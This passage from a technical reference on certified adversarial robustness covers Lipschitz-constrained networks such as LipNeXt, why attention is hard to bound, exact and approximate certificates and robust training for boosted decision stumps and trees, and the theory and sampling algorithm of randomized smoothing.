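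The second change was a new loss, called EMMA, that pushes all the rival classes away at once. GloRo's loss pushes away only the closest rival, which keeps changing during training when there are many classes. Early in training on TinyImageNet, the closest rival differed from one pass over the data to the next for more than 30% of images. The finished network certified 35.0% of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, and checking all of them took less than a minute.

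LipNeXt (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, January 2026) has up to two billion parameters. It uses orthogonal matrices and trains them by small rotations, which are computed with the matrix exponential. Large models learn in small steps, so the first few terms of the exponential's series are usually accurate enough. Once per pass over the data, the program replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one to remove accumulated error.

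LipNeXt has no convolutions. Hu and colleagues proved that a convolution acting on one channel at a time, with the image's edges wrapped around, preserves distances only if its kernel has a single non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image and possibly changes its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts about a quarter of its channels by one position, some in each of four directions, and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. Without the shifts, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 73.2% to 53.6%. The activation takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged.

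The usual budget in this work is 36/255, or about 0.14. This lets an attacker change one colour value by 36 steps out of 255, or all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by about 0.65 steps each. In the table below, BRONet is a 2025 network built from BRO layers. "Generated" means training also used synthetic images from a diffusion model. Accuracies are percentages.

| Dataset | Network | Parameters | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy at 36/255 |
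|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | GloRo, 2021 | 2 million | 77.0 | 58.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | LiResNet, 2023 | 49 million | 81.3 | 66.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt, 2026 | 256 million | 85.0 | 73.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt, generated | 512 million | 92.7 | 81.7 |
| ImageNet | LiResNet, 2023 | 86 million | 45.6 | 35.0 |
| ImageNet | BRONet, 2025 | 86 million | 49.3 | 37.6 |
| ImageNet | BRONet, generated | 86 million | 52.3 | 40.7 |
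| ImageNet | LipNeXt, 2026 | 1 billion | 55.9 | 40.3 |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt, 2026 | 2 billion | 57.0 | 41.2 |

Making a network larger improves certified accuracy, but slowly. Doubling LipNeXt from one to two billion parameters added 0.9 points on ImageNet, and BRONet trained with generated images slightly outperforms the one-billion-parameter LipNeXt trained without them. Size matters more at larger perturbation budgets. At a budget of 1, a two-billion-parameter LipNeXt trained for that budget reaches 22.4% certified accuracy, compared with 14.2% for LiResNet.

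Each certificate requires one pass through the network, whatever its size, although a pass through two billion parameters takes considerable computation. Averaging over random noise certifies more images but needs many passes. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) reports 56.08% on ImageNet at a distance of 0.14, using 2,000 passes per image and a different architecture.

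### What the limit costs

The most visible drawback of these networks is lower ordinary accuracy. The largest LipNeXt classifies 57.0% of clean ImageNet images correctly when trained for a budget of 36/255, and 41.0% when trained for a budget of 1. Part of the difficulty is the number of classes, since the network has to keep a gap between every pair of neighbouring classes. In the 2023 experiments, going from 100 ImageNet classes to all 1,000 lowered both ordinary and certified accuracy by about 30%, while an ordinarily trained network lost about 10%. Smoothness also requires more parameters. Hu and colleagues cite a result by Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke that a smooth boundary needs about d times as many as an unconstrained one, where d is the number of input coordinates.

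The certificates are also much weaker against l-infinity attacks. Changing each of d coordinates by ε gives an l2 distance of ε√d, so an l2 radius must be divided by √d to cover such attacks. For CIFAR-10, √d is about 55. The 512-million-parameter LipNeXt certifies 55.8% of images at an l2 distance of 108/255, which covers l-infinity changes of up to about 1.95/255. The retuned MTL-IBP network, which is far smaller and was trained against l-infinity changes, certifies 66.04% at 2/255, though its ordinary accuracy is about nine points lower. SortNet's results at 8/255 show that building the limit directly in l-infinity can work, but Leino and colleagues found that the product of layer norms gives a loose bound in l-infinity. An l2 radius covers l1 attacks of the same size, because the l1 distance is never smaller than the l2 distance.

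The third cost is freedom of design. Every component needs a small, known constant, and several standard ones have none.

### Why attention is hard to bound

A transformer splits its input into tokens, such as patches of an image or pieces of words. Its attention layers replace each token with a weighted average of all the tokens. The weights depend on scores computed by multiplying one token by another, so doubling every token's values quadruples the scores. As these values grow, a tiny change in them can shift the average from one large value to another.

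Three one-number tokens, 0, t and −t, show the effect when all the learned weights are 1. The first token's scores are all zero, so its output is the plain average of the three tokens, which is 0. Raising the first token to 1/t changes its scores against the other two to 1 and −1, and its output to roughly 0.58t. For t = 10, a change of 0.1 in the input moves the output by about 5.8, or 58 times as much. For t = 100 the ratio is about 5,750, and it keeps growing with t, so no single constant bounds this ratio for every t.

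Attention can have a finite Lipschitz constant if the size of its inputs is limited. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) uses such a limit to construct attention layers with constant 1, with a step size that depends on the permitted input range. Layer normalisation, another standard part of transformers, divides by the spread of a token's values, so its sensitivity grows without limit as the spread approaches zero.

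Attention has a finite Lipschitz constant if it compares tokens by negative squared distance instead of by dot product, but the known bound on that constant grows with the number of tokens. Delattre and Cao consider such bounds vacuous for inputs of several thousand tokens. In the 2023 experiments on CIFAR-10, a transformer with Lipschitz attention reached 56.6% certified accuracy. Replacing attention with fixed mixing weights and making the residual blocks linear raised this to 63.3%, still below LiResNet's 66.9%. As of October 2026, Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, and they see Lipschitz transformers as more useful for stabilising training than for certification.

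## Boosted stumps and trees

A decision tree's output is flat almost everywhere but jumps at certain input values, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant and cannot be certified the way Lipschitz networks are, by relying on scores that change slowly. The linear relaxations used for ReLU networks do not apply directly either. But each leaf covers a box of inputs, and an l-infinity budget also describes a box, so it is easy to check whether a perturbed input can reach a given leaf by testing whether the two boxes overlap.

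The smallest tree is a decision stump, which has one test and two leaves. It outputs w_l if feature j is below a threshold b, and w_l + w_r otherwise. Practical models add up many stumps or trees:

F(x) = f_1(x) + f_2(x) + … + f_T(x),

and the predicted class is positive when F(x) is above zero. Boosting builds this sum one piece at a time. With labels y of +1 or −1 and the loss exp(−y·F(x)), each new piece concentrates on the training points that the current sum gets wrong or only barely right. XGBoost and LightGBM are popular boosting programs. A random forest instead trains its trees separately and averages them.

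Boosted stumps and trees suit tabular data, where the columns might hold age, income and blood pressure. Each test in a tree compares one column with a threshold in that column's units, so the columns need no common scale and a person can read the tests. *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles* (Horváth, Müller et al., 2022) names medicine and finance as fields that favour such models.

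Ordinary training leaves boosted trees easy to fool. In *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015) trained seven kinds of model to tell handwritten 2s from 6s and looked for the smallest change to an image that fooled each one. The boosted trees and the random forest misclassified at most 0.25% of ordinary test images, but they were the easiest to fool whether the change was measured in l0, l1, l2 or l-infinity distance.

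### An exact certificate for stumps

Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, showed that a sum of stumps has an exact l-infinity certificate that is fast to compute. Each stump reads one feature, so the stumps can be grouped by feature, and F(x) becomes a sum of functions g_k(x_k), one for each feature k. An l-infinity attacker can move every feature by up to ε, and moving one leaves the allowance for the others untouched. The worst case therefore separates:

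min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of y·F(x + δ) = sum over k of [min over |δ_k| ≤ ε of y·g_k(x_k + δ_k)].

Each g_k is constant between thresholds, so its minimum takes only a short search:

1. Collect the thresholds on feature k that lie between x_k − ε and x_k + ε, and sort them.
2. Start at the lower end and move up, updating the total at each threshold.
3. Keep the lowest total.

If the lowest totals for all the features add up to more than zero, the input has a certificate. If not, the feature values that produced those totals form an adversarial example, so the method is sound and complete. Sorting is the slowest part, and the check takes O(T log T) time for T stumps. On a dataset for detecting non-coding RNA, the method certified the full test set in 69 milliseconds, while a general-purpose solver needed 6.5 minutes.

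For example, suppose a positive input has a first feature of 0.5 and the budget is 0.2. Stump A gives +1 if the feature is at least 0.4 and −1 otherwise. Stump B gives +1 if the feature is below 0.6 and −1 otherwise. The rest of the ensemble contributes a fixed 0.5.

| Value of the feature | Stump A | Stump B | Rest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to just under 0.4 | −1 | +1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 to just under 0.6 | +1 | +1 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
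| 0.6 to 0.7 | +1 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The minimum is 0.5, so the prediction is robust.

### A bound for trees

A tree of greater depth mixes several features, so the sum no longer separates by feature. But the verifier can still find the worst reachable leaf of each tree on its own, and Andriushchenko and Hein add up these separate worst cases:

min of y·F(x + δ) ≥ sum over t of [min of y·f_t(x + δ)].

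If the right-hand side is positive, the input is certified. The calculation visits each leaf at most once. With more than two classes, the verifier subtracts each rival class's trees from those of the predicted class and applies the same bound to each difference.

The bound is sound but incomplete. If we treat A and B in the example as two trees, the bound takes −1 from each and gives −1 − 1 + 0.5 = −1.5, so it does not certify the input. But no input reaches that score, because A gives −1 only below 0.4 and B gives −1 only at 0.6 or above. Interval bounds on a neural network fail in the same way.

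### Closing the gap with cliques and exact solvers

*Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) removes such conflicts by checking which leaves can occur together. The method builds a graph with one node for every reachable leaf, and connects two leaves from different trees if their boxes overlap. If every pair of boxes in a collection overlaps, then all of them share a common region. A set of leaves, one from each tree, can therefore occur together exactly when every two of them are connected. Such a set is called a clique, and the worst clique gives the exact minimum.

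Listing all the cliques takes too long for a large ensemble, so the method works in levels. It merges the trees in small groups, usually of two to four, and lists the possible combinations within each group. Each combination has its own box, so the group behaves like a single larger tree. Adding the groups' worst cases gives a bound, and merging the groups again tightens it. Without any merging, the bound is the same as Andriushchenko and Hein's.

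In the example, merging A and B leaves three possible pairs of outputs, (−1, +1), (+1, +1) and (+1, −1). Their lowest sum is zero, so the bound rises from −1.5 to the exact value of 0.5.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on ordinary boosted trees for nine datasets. The radius it proved averaged between 66% and 100% of the exact radius, depending on the dataset. On HIGGS, a physics dataset, it took 1.29 seconds per input, compared with 68 minutes for the exact solver, and proved a radius 79% as large. But computation time grows exponentially as the groups get larger, and *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (2020) notes that the method stalls after a few merging steps.

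The exact solver in these comparisons comes from Kantchelian and colleagues, who proved that the problem is NP-complete. They wrote the attacker's task as a mixed-integer linear program, which minimises a linear function subject to linear constraints when some variables must be integers, here 0 or 1. Each distinct test gets a variable that is 1 if the altered input passes it, and each leaf gets a variable that is 1 if the input ends there. The constraints require the test results to be consistent, exactly one leaf per tree to match them, and the leaf values to add up to a score for the opposite class. The program minimises the size of the change to the input.

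In the example, let p be 1 if the feature is below 0.4 and q be 1 if it is below 0.6. The constraint p ≤ q rules out p = 1 with q = 0, the impossible case that made the tree bound inaccurate.

The solver returns the true distance to the nearest adversarial example. Using the program to check only whether an attack exists within a fixed budget is faster, by about two orders of magnitude on average in Andriushchenko and Hein's tests. Letting the 0-or-1 variables take fractional values can give a much weaker bound than solving the program exactly. On ordinary trees for the digits 2 and 6, Chen and colleagues proved an average radius of 0.016 with this relaxation and 0.046 with the clique method, compared with a true average of 0.057.

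### Training against the worst case

Andriushchenko and Hein also use their certificates to train the model. Each time robust boosting adds a stump, it picks the feature, threshold and leaf values that most reduce the worst-case loss on the training data, rather than the ordinary loss that standard boosting uses.

For a fixed feature and threshold, this problem is convex, so a simple search finds the best leaf values. Suppose the attacker can push a training point with y = +1 to either side of a new stump's threshold, and the other stumps contribute the same amount on both sides. The stump's worst contribution is then the smaller of w_l and w_l + w_r. The smaller of two linear functions is concave, and applying a convex loss that falls as the score rises to a concave function gives a convex one. Summing the losses over the training points keeps the problem convex. The same argument holds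 for any number of leaves and when the other stumps' contributions vary.

The candidate thresholds for each training point are x − ε and x + ε, just too far away for the attacker to push the point across. For stumps, the method minimises the exact worst-case loss. For trees, it minimises the upper bound obtained by adding up separate worst cases.

Trees need one more step because the program grows them greedily, one split at a time. An attacker can push a training point into any of several branches, so a split that helps in its own branch may not lower the bound for the whole tree. After growing a tree, the program works back from the leaves, removing splits until the bound on the whole training set has fallen. At worst, only the root split remains, and that split is sure to lower the bound. Boosting often adds only a fraction of each new tree, which by convexity still lowers the bound if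 the full tree does.

The training time grows with the square of the number of training points, n, compared with n log n for XGBoost. One NeurIPS referee of *Provably robust boosted decision stumps and trees against adversarial attacks* (2019) worried that this would rule out huge datasets, and another asked why a model as restricted as the stump ensemble matters.

### Results in 2019

On a breast-cancer dataset with features scaled from 0 to 1, ordinary stumps had a robust test error of 98.5% at a budget of 0.3. Robust training reduced it to 10.9% but raised the error without an attack from 2.9% to 5.1%. The test set has only 137 cases, so 10.9% is 15 cases.

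The table gives robust test errors, in percent, for trees of depth four. "Attack-trained" trees were trained on adversarial examples found by random search. "Earlier robust trees" use Hongge Chen and co-authors' method from earlier in 2019, which approximates the worst case at each split without a guarantee. The last two columns are for Andriushchenko and Hein's trees, first with the exact solver and then with the fast bound.

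| Dataset and budget | Ordinary | Attack-trained | Earlier robust trees | New trees, exact | New trees, fast bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, 0.3 | 81.0 | 27.0 | 13.1 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Diabetes, 0.05 | 55.2 | 46.8 | 40.3 | 35.7 | 35.7 |
| Digits 2 and 6, 0.3 | 89.6 | 15.1 | 6.9 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| Sandals and sneakers, 0.1 | 99.8 | 14.1 | 13.2 | 8.0 | 8.1 |
| Two speed-limit signs, 8/255 | 31.4 | 26.7 | 28.8 | 20.9 | 21.4 |

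The diabetes result is less impressive than it looks. About 35% of the people in that dataset have diabetes, so a model that always predicted "no diabetes" would be about as accurate under attack.

For boosted stumps and trees, attack-based training does worse than certified training even on true robust error, although it usually gives the more robust model for neural networks. Andriushchenko and Hein attribute this to the quality of the upper bound on the worst-case loss. When that bound is tight and easy to compute, there is little reason to train on the lower bound that an attack provides.

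Researchers still train trees on attacked examples. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) trains XGBoost and random forests with added copies of training examples perturbed by the Square Attack, a random search that needs no gradient. The added copies equal 25% of the training set. Under the same attack, the resulting XGBoost model had only 32% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.167 and 7% at 0.3. On a phishing dataset, this training made a random forest less robust at moderate budgets.

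Andriushchenko and Hein also compared deeper trees with the certified convolutional networks of the time. On MNIST digits at a budget of 0.3, the trees had a robust test error of 12.46%, while the best network in the comparison, trained with interval bounds, had a certified upper bound of 8.05%. The trees' MNIST figure comes from the exact solver, which ran for 5.5 days. The fast bound took 4.6 seconds and gave 15.8%. On Fashion-MNIST, which contains clothing images, the trees had 23.17% at a budget of 0.1 and the best network 30.70%. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the trees had 74.69% and the best network 67.96%.

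Trees that look at individual pixels do not represent shape and fail if the image shifts slightly, so it was surprising that they came close to the networks. Andriushchenko and Hein took this as a sign that certified training was constraining the networks too heavily. Networks have since moved ahead on CIFAR-10, where SortNet's robust test error at this budget is at most 59.61%.

### Why the bound is nearly exact after robust training

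The fast bound is within half a percentage point of the exact error for every robustly trained model in the table. It can be much looser for ordinary trees. On the digits 2 and 6, the bound is 100% and the exact error is 89.6%. On the diabetes data, the bound is 61.7% and the exact error is 55.2%.

Threshold positions largely explain the difference. More than 80% of MNIST pixels are either 0 or 1. In ordinary trees, most thresholds are very close to those two values, so a small change to a pixel can cross many of them at once. In the robust trees for the digits 2 and 6, nearly all thresholds are between 0.3 and 0.7, so an attacker with a budget of 0.3 cannot push a pixel that starts at 0 or 1 across them.

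If the attacker cannot cross any threshold that matters in a tree, the tree's worst case is its actual output, so the tree adds no slack to the bound. The bound is loose only when the attacker can influence several trees but cannot cause the worst case in all of them at once. Training on the bound penalises these conflicts between trees as if they were real attacks, so it favours ensembles with few conflicts. Interval training has a similar effect on neural networks, but it reduces their ordinary accuracy much more.

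### Ensembles built to be easy to verify

*Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023) introduced "large-spread" ensembles, which rule out the conflicts entirely. In these ensembles, any two thresholds on the same feature in different trees are more than twice the budget ε apart. An attacker can move a feature only within an interval of width 2ε, so each feature can affect at most one tree. In the example, the thresholds 0.4 and 0.6 are 0.2 apart, less than the required 0.4, which is why adding separate worst cases failed.

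The 2023 method applied to forests that take a majority vote, and it pruned an ordinary forest to make it large-spread. Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2024) extended the idea to boosted trees in *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles*. Once their version of LightGBM chooses a threshold, later trees cannot use another threshold on the same feature that is too close to it. For l-infinity attacks, adding up each tree's worst reachable leaf then gives the ensemble's exact worst-case score, in time linear in the size of the ensemble.

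They tested l-infinity budgets on three two-class datasets, and the restriction did not measurably reduce accuracy. Verifying 500 Fashion-MNIST images at the largest budget took 4 seconds for the large-spread ensemble, while SILVA, an exact verifier, took 3,448 seconds on an ordinary ensemble of the same size. On Webspam, a spam dataset, SILVA with a limit of ten seconds per input could establish only that the best ordinary model was robust on between 61% and 98% of inputs. For the large-spread model, the exact figure was 96%. On the MNIST digits, however, SILVA was as fast or faster.

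These experiments used small budgets, at most 0.03 on MNIST. At a budget of 0.3, thresholds in different trees would have to be more than 0.6 apart. Since the scale runs from 0 to 1, at most two trees could use each feature, so the restriction would probably reduce accuracy much more.

### Other distances

The stump certificate is fast to compute because the attacker has a separate allowance for each feature. Under l1 or l2, all features share one allowance. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved in *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees* that exact verification is then NP-complete even for stumps. The attacker has to solve a knapsack problem, choosing which thresholds to cross to lower the score as much as possible while keeping the distances to those thresholds within the shared allowance.

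Large-spread trees also have this problem. Calzavara and colleagues give the example of a tree in which changing one feature by 1 shifts the score by 0.1, while changing another by 5 shifts it by 0.6. Which change is better for the attacker depends on how far the same amount of perturbation could shift the scores of the other trees, so the verifier has to consider all the trees together.

Dynamic programming works well in practice for certifying boosted stumps. Wang and colleagues divide the attacker's perturbation budget into small steps and go through the features one at a time, recording the lowest score the attacker could reach for each amount used. They round in the attacker's favour, so the certificates remain sound. For stumps trained on the digits 2 and 6, the method showed that the l1 robust test error was at most 9.69%. The exact error was 9.64%, which took about 80 times as long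 to compute. The same bound can guide training against l1 attacks.

Robustness under the l0 distance is easy to verify for stumps. If the attacker may set any K features to any value, the verifier finds the largest drop that each feature can cause and adds up the K largest. Wang and colleagues used this method, which is exact, on stumps trained for l-infinity robustness. With one feature changed, the robust test error was 26.43% on the digits 2 and 6, 95.62% on the breast-cancer data and 100% on the diabetes data. The two medical datasets have only ten and eight features, respectively, and a small ensemble may rely heavily on a single feature.

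Training against l0 attacks can also make boosted trees more vulnerable under other norms. Kantchelian and colleagues hardened boosted trees by adding attacked images to the training data in every round of boosting, more than 11 million images in all, each with up to 28 changed pixels. The hardened trees were the most robust of their models under l0, but they were easier to fool than the original trees under l1, l2 and l-infinity.

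Horváth and colleagues certify stumps under shared budgets by smoothing them. A smoothed classifier returns the class that its base model gives most often when random noise is added to the input, and the size of that majority determines a certified radius. For most models the majority has to be estimated by sampling, but for stumps it can be computed exactly because the noise in each feature is independent, so the certificates are deterministic. Their method finds the probability of each possible output for one feature at a time and combines these probabilities by dynamic programming, with leaf values rounded to a grid to keep the table small. Computing certificates for about 2,000 images of the digits 2 and 6 took 1.2 seconds in total.

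The method also covers categorical columns, such as profession or loan type, where numerical distance makes no sense. For each one, the program finds the most harmful category, then adds up the largest effects that a permitted number of changes could have. The resulting certificate holds even if an attacker changes several categories and also moves the numerical features within a radius. Horváth and colleagues report up to four times the certified accuracy of earlier methods for tree-based models.

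### Realistic budgets for tables

Most of the results above assume that every column is scaled to run from 0 to 1 and that an attacker can change each one by the same amount. This is reasonable for pixels, but in a loan application it would let the applicant change their age as easily as their stated income. An attacker can usually falsify some columns easily, others only with difficulty or in one direction, and some not at all.

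The l-infinity certificates are no harder to compute when each feature has its own limit. For stumps, each feature's minimum is taken over its own interval, which can be lopsided or have zero width. Chen and colleagues point out that their clique method also works for any box. To look for features that cannot change a prediction on their own, they let one feature vary over its full range and fix the rest.

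Verification is harder when the attacker has a total cost limit and features have different costs. Adding up the K largest drops in the score no longer gives the answer, and even l0 verification of stumps becomes a knapsack problem. Suppose three features can lower the score by 4, 3 and 3 at costs of 5, 3 and 3, and the attacker can spend 6. Changing the first feature lowers the score by 4 and leaves too little to change another, while changing the other two lowers it by 6. The exact solver of Kantchelian and colleagues accepts a separate cost for each feature, and *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) uses it as the strongest possible attacker who knows the whole model.

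Columns can also depend on one another. If a table stores a category as several yes-or-no columns, exactly one of them must be "yes", and a solver can include that rule as a constraint. *CaFA* (2025), which attacks neural networks trained on tables, defines a threat model with a cost limit and feasibility rules, and extracts the rules automatically from the data. Other attacks surveyed in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) weight each feature by its importance to human experts, so that they change the columns an expert is least likely to check.

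A certificate computed without such rules is still valid because it covers all the feasible inputs, but it may be too pessimistic because it also covers some impossible ones. Rules learned from data can be false, and a verifier that uses a false rule could miss a real attack.

The threat model can matter as much as the training method. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) ran the exact solver on a random forest and an XGBoost model that detect network intrusions, allowing only constrained changes to the recorded traffic. The certified detection rate is the share of malicious traffic that the model is proved to flag against any attack within the budget. At a budget of 0.2, this rate was at least 99.8% for the forest and 100.0% for XGBoost. At 0.5, it was at least 98.8% and 99.3%, respectively. The researchers had not expected trees to be so robust, because earlier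 attacks had easily fooled them, and the solver's proofs do not explain why these models were.

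## Randomized smoothing: a certificate from random noise

The methods so far depend on a model's internal structure, such as a network's weights or the boxes that a tree's leaves cover. Randomized smoothing needs only the model's predictions, so it works with any architecture, including networks too large for a verifier to handle. It runs the model on many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common prediction. A small change to the input shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, which limits how many of the predictions can change.

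Let f be the base model. The smoothed classifier g returns

g(x) = the class c with the largest probability P(f(x + η) = c), where η ~ N(0, σ²I).

The noise η adds an independent Gaussian number to every coordinate, with mean zero and the same standard deviation σ for every input. This noise is far larger than the attacks it guards against. An ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, so noise with σ = 0.25 has an l2 length of about 97, whereas the certified radii for that σ are below 1.

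### From differential privacy to a tight radius

Researchers had already proposed votes among noisy copies as a defence, but without a proof. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) supplied one using differential privacy, which limits what a published result can reveal about any one record in a database. Differential privacy adds noise to the computation so that changing one record can raise the probability of any outcome to at most e^β times its original value plus γ, where β and γ are small numbers.

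Lecuyer and colleagues treated an image as the database and its pixels as the records. Their system, PixelDP, averages the base model's class scores over the noise. Let s_A be the average score of the top class and s_B that of a rival, both between 0 and 1. After any permitted attack, the privacy guarantee implies that

top score ≥ (s_A − γ)/e^β and rival score ≤ e^β·s_B + γ.

The prediction is certified if the lower limit on the top score is above the upper limit on every rival's score. With s_A = 0.9, s_B = 0.1, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.05, the top score stays above 0.51 and the rival's stays below 0.22. If the noise has σ = 0.5, these limits hold at the privacy values β and γ for l2 changes of up to about 0.1.

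Later computation cannot undo a privacy guarantee, so PixelDP can add its noise anywhere early in the network. For ImageNet, Lecuyer and colleagues trained a small noisy autoencoder (a network that reproduces its input) and placed it in front of an existing classifier. This gave the first certificates at ImageNet scale. Certified accuracy was about 60% at an l2 distance of 0.1, and ordinary accuracy fell by 8.5 points.

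The smoothed classifier was always more robust than this bound could prove. Bai Li and co-authors improved the bound later in 2018 using information theory. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, then found the largest radius that the vote shares can support. Suppose that under the noise the base model returns class A with probability at least p_A, and every other class with probability at most p_B, where p_A ≥ p_B. Then g returns A for every change of l2 length below

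R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian random variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, Φ⁻¹(0.841) ≈ 1 and Φ⁻¹(0.977) ≈ 2.

All the other classes together have probability at most 1 − p_A, so we can always set p_B to that value. Since Φ⁻¹(1 − p) = −Φ⁻¹(p), the formula then becomes the one-sided radius

R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

The one-sided form gives a much smaller radius than the full formula when the remaining votes spread over many classes. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.6 and p_B = 0.1, the full formula gives a radius of 0.38 and the one-sided form only 0.13. Cohen and colleagues used the simpler form because they found most of the remaining votes usually go to a single rival class.

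For σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, PixelDP's bound gives a radius of about 0.28 with the best choice of β and γ, while the new formula gives 1.16.

### Why the worst base model is a half-space

Suppose an attack adds a fixed perturbation δ to the input x. Noisy copies of the original input follow the distribution X = N(x, σ²I), and noisy copies of the attacked input follow Y = N(x + δ, σ²I). The two distributions have the same shape, but their centres are ‖δ‖ apart. We know only that the base model assigns class A to at least a fraction p of the noisy copies of x. To certify the input, we need the smallest fraction of the noisy copies of x + δ that the model could assign to A.

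Imagine designing the worst possible base model. The region it labels A has to contain a share p of the first cloud but should contain as little of the second as possible. The best points to include are those where the second cloud is thin compared with the first. So we rank all points by the ratio

density of Y at z / density of X at z

and label them A from the lowest ratio upwards, until the region contains exactly p of the first cloud. Call this region S. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, which Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 for statistical tests, states that no other choice does better.

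The proof compares S with any other region that contains the same share of the first cloud. That region leaves out part of S and includes something outside S instead, and both parts contain the same amount m of the first cloud. If t is the highest ratio in S, the part left out contains at most t × m of the second cloud, and the part added contains at least t × m. The swap therefore cannot reduce the region's share of the second cloud. Enlarging the region cannot reduce it either, so a model that gives A more than p of the first cloud must also give A at least as much of the second cloud as S contains.

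For two Gaussian clouds with the same σ, the ratio is

exp( δ·(z − x)/σ² − ‖δ‖²/(2σ²) ).

Only δ·(z − x) varies from point to point, and it measures how far z lies from x in the direction of the attack. The worst region is therefore a half-space, everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. The noise along δ is a one-dimensional Gaussian, so the boundary must lie σΦ⁻¹(p) from x for the half-space to contain a share p of the first cloud.

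The attack moves the centre of the cloud a distance ‖δ‖ towards this boundary. The share that remains on the A side is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ),

which is above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p). This is the one-sided radius. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, class A keeps at least 91% of the votes after a change of length 0.5, at least 63% after a change of length 1, and possibly only half at 1.16.

By the same argument, a rival's share can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ). Setting this bound equal to A's lowest possible share, with p = p_A, and solving for ‖δ‖ gives R in the two-sided formula.

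The threshold of one half comes from majority voting, but the proof also works for other thresholds. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a lower threshold τ for a safety filter, where missing an unsafe request is worse than a false alarm. The radius becomes σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(τ)). If 90% of a request's noisy copies look unsafe and the threshold is 10%, the radius is twice the radius under majority voting. The lower threshold also makes the filter block more harmless requests.

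A shorter proof connects smoothing to the Lipschitz networks described earlier. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) shows that applying Φ⁻¹ to a class's vote share gives a value that changes at a rate of at most 1/σ, even if the base model's output jumps abruptly. The gap between two classes' values can therefore shrink at a rate of at most 2/σ. Brau and colleagues point out that dividing the gap by this rate gives exactly R. Adding noise thus limits sensitivity for any base model, without requiring orthogonal weights.

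Cohen and colleagues had dropped differential privacy to get the tight result, but *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues, 2024) recovered the same radius from a newer definition of privacy that is itself based on hypothesis tests. The older bound was loose because β and γ only roughly describe how much two Gaussian distributions overlap. The privacy approach also covers models that make several noisy observations of an input, using each one to guide the next. Two observations, each with σ = 0.71, allow the same radius as one with σ = 0.5.

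### How tight the radius is

The half-space is a possible base model, and its smoothed version changes class once an attack exceeds R. A proof that uses only the vote shares therefore cannot certify a larger radius. *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* (2020) likewise describes the result as the largest possible certificate given only the top class's probability.

For a linear base model with two classes, the radius is exact. The linear classifier from the first part of this reference, with w = (3, 4) and b = −2, is at distance 1 from its boundary at x = (1, 1), and smoothing does not change its predictions. With σ = 0.5, a noisy copy of x stays on the same side of the boundary with probability Φ(2), or 97.7%, which gives a radius of 0.5 × 2 = 1. Doubling σ lowers the probability to Φ(1), or 84.1%, but the radius is still 1 × 1 = 1.

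For other base models, the certified radius can be far smaller than the true one. Cohen and colleagues construct an example on a line, with σ = 1. The base model returns class B between −0.66 and 0.66, and class A everywhere else. At x = 0, about 51% of noisy copies fall outside the interval, so the smoothed classifier returns A with a certified radius of only about 0.025. Moving x in either direction puts fewer noisy copies inside the interval, so the smoothed classifier returns A everywhere and its true radius is infinite. The theorem gives the smaller radius because a base model that returns A on a half-space and B elsewhere could produce the same 51%, and its true radius would be only about 0.025.

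### The certification algorithm

For a neural network, nobody can compute p_A exactly, so the algorithm estimates it by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used these steps and settings:

1. Run the base model on 100 noisy copies of the input and note the most common class.
2. Run it on 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many receive that class.
3. From this count, compute a lower bound on the class's probability that is wrong with probability at most 0.001.
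4. If the bound is at most one half, abstain. Otherwise return the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(lower bound).

The second step needs new samples because the class that wins the first vote may have won partly by luck, and reusing those votes would inflate the estimate of its probability. If the first step picks the wrong class, that class usually has a probability below one half, so the algorithm abstains. A wrong pick can leave the input without a certificate, but it does not raise the error rate above 0.001.

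The lower bound comes from a method that Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published in 1934. Suppose the classifier assigns the class to k of n copies. For any candidate probability p, the binomial distribution gives the chance that k or more copies would receive the class. This chance shrinks as p falls, and the Clopper–Pearson bound is the value of p at which it equals the permitted error, here 0.001. The bound exceeds the true probability in at most one run in a thousand.

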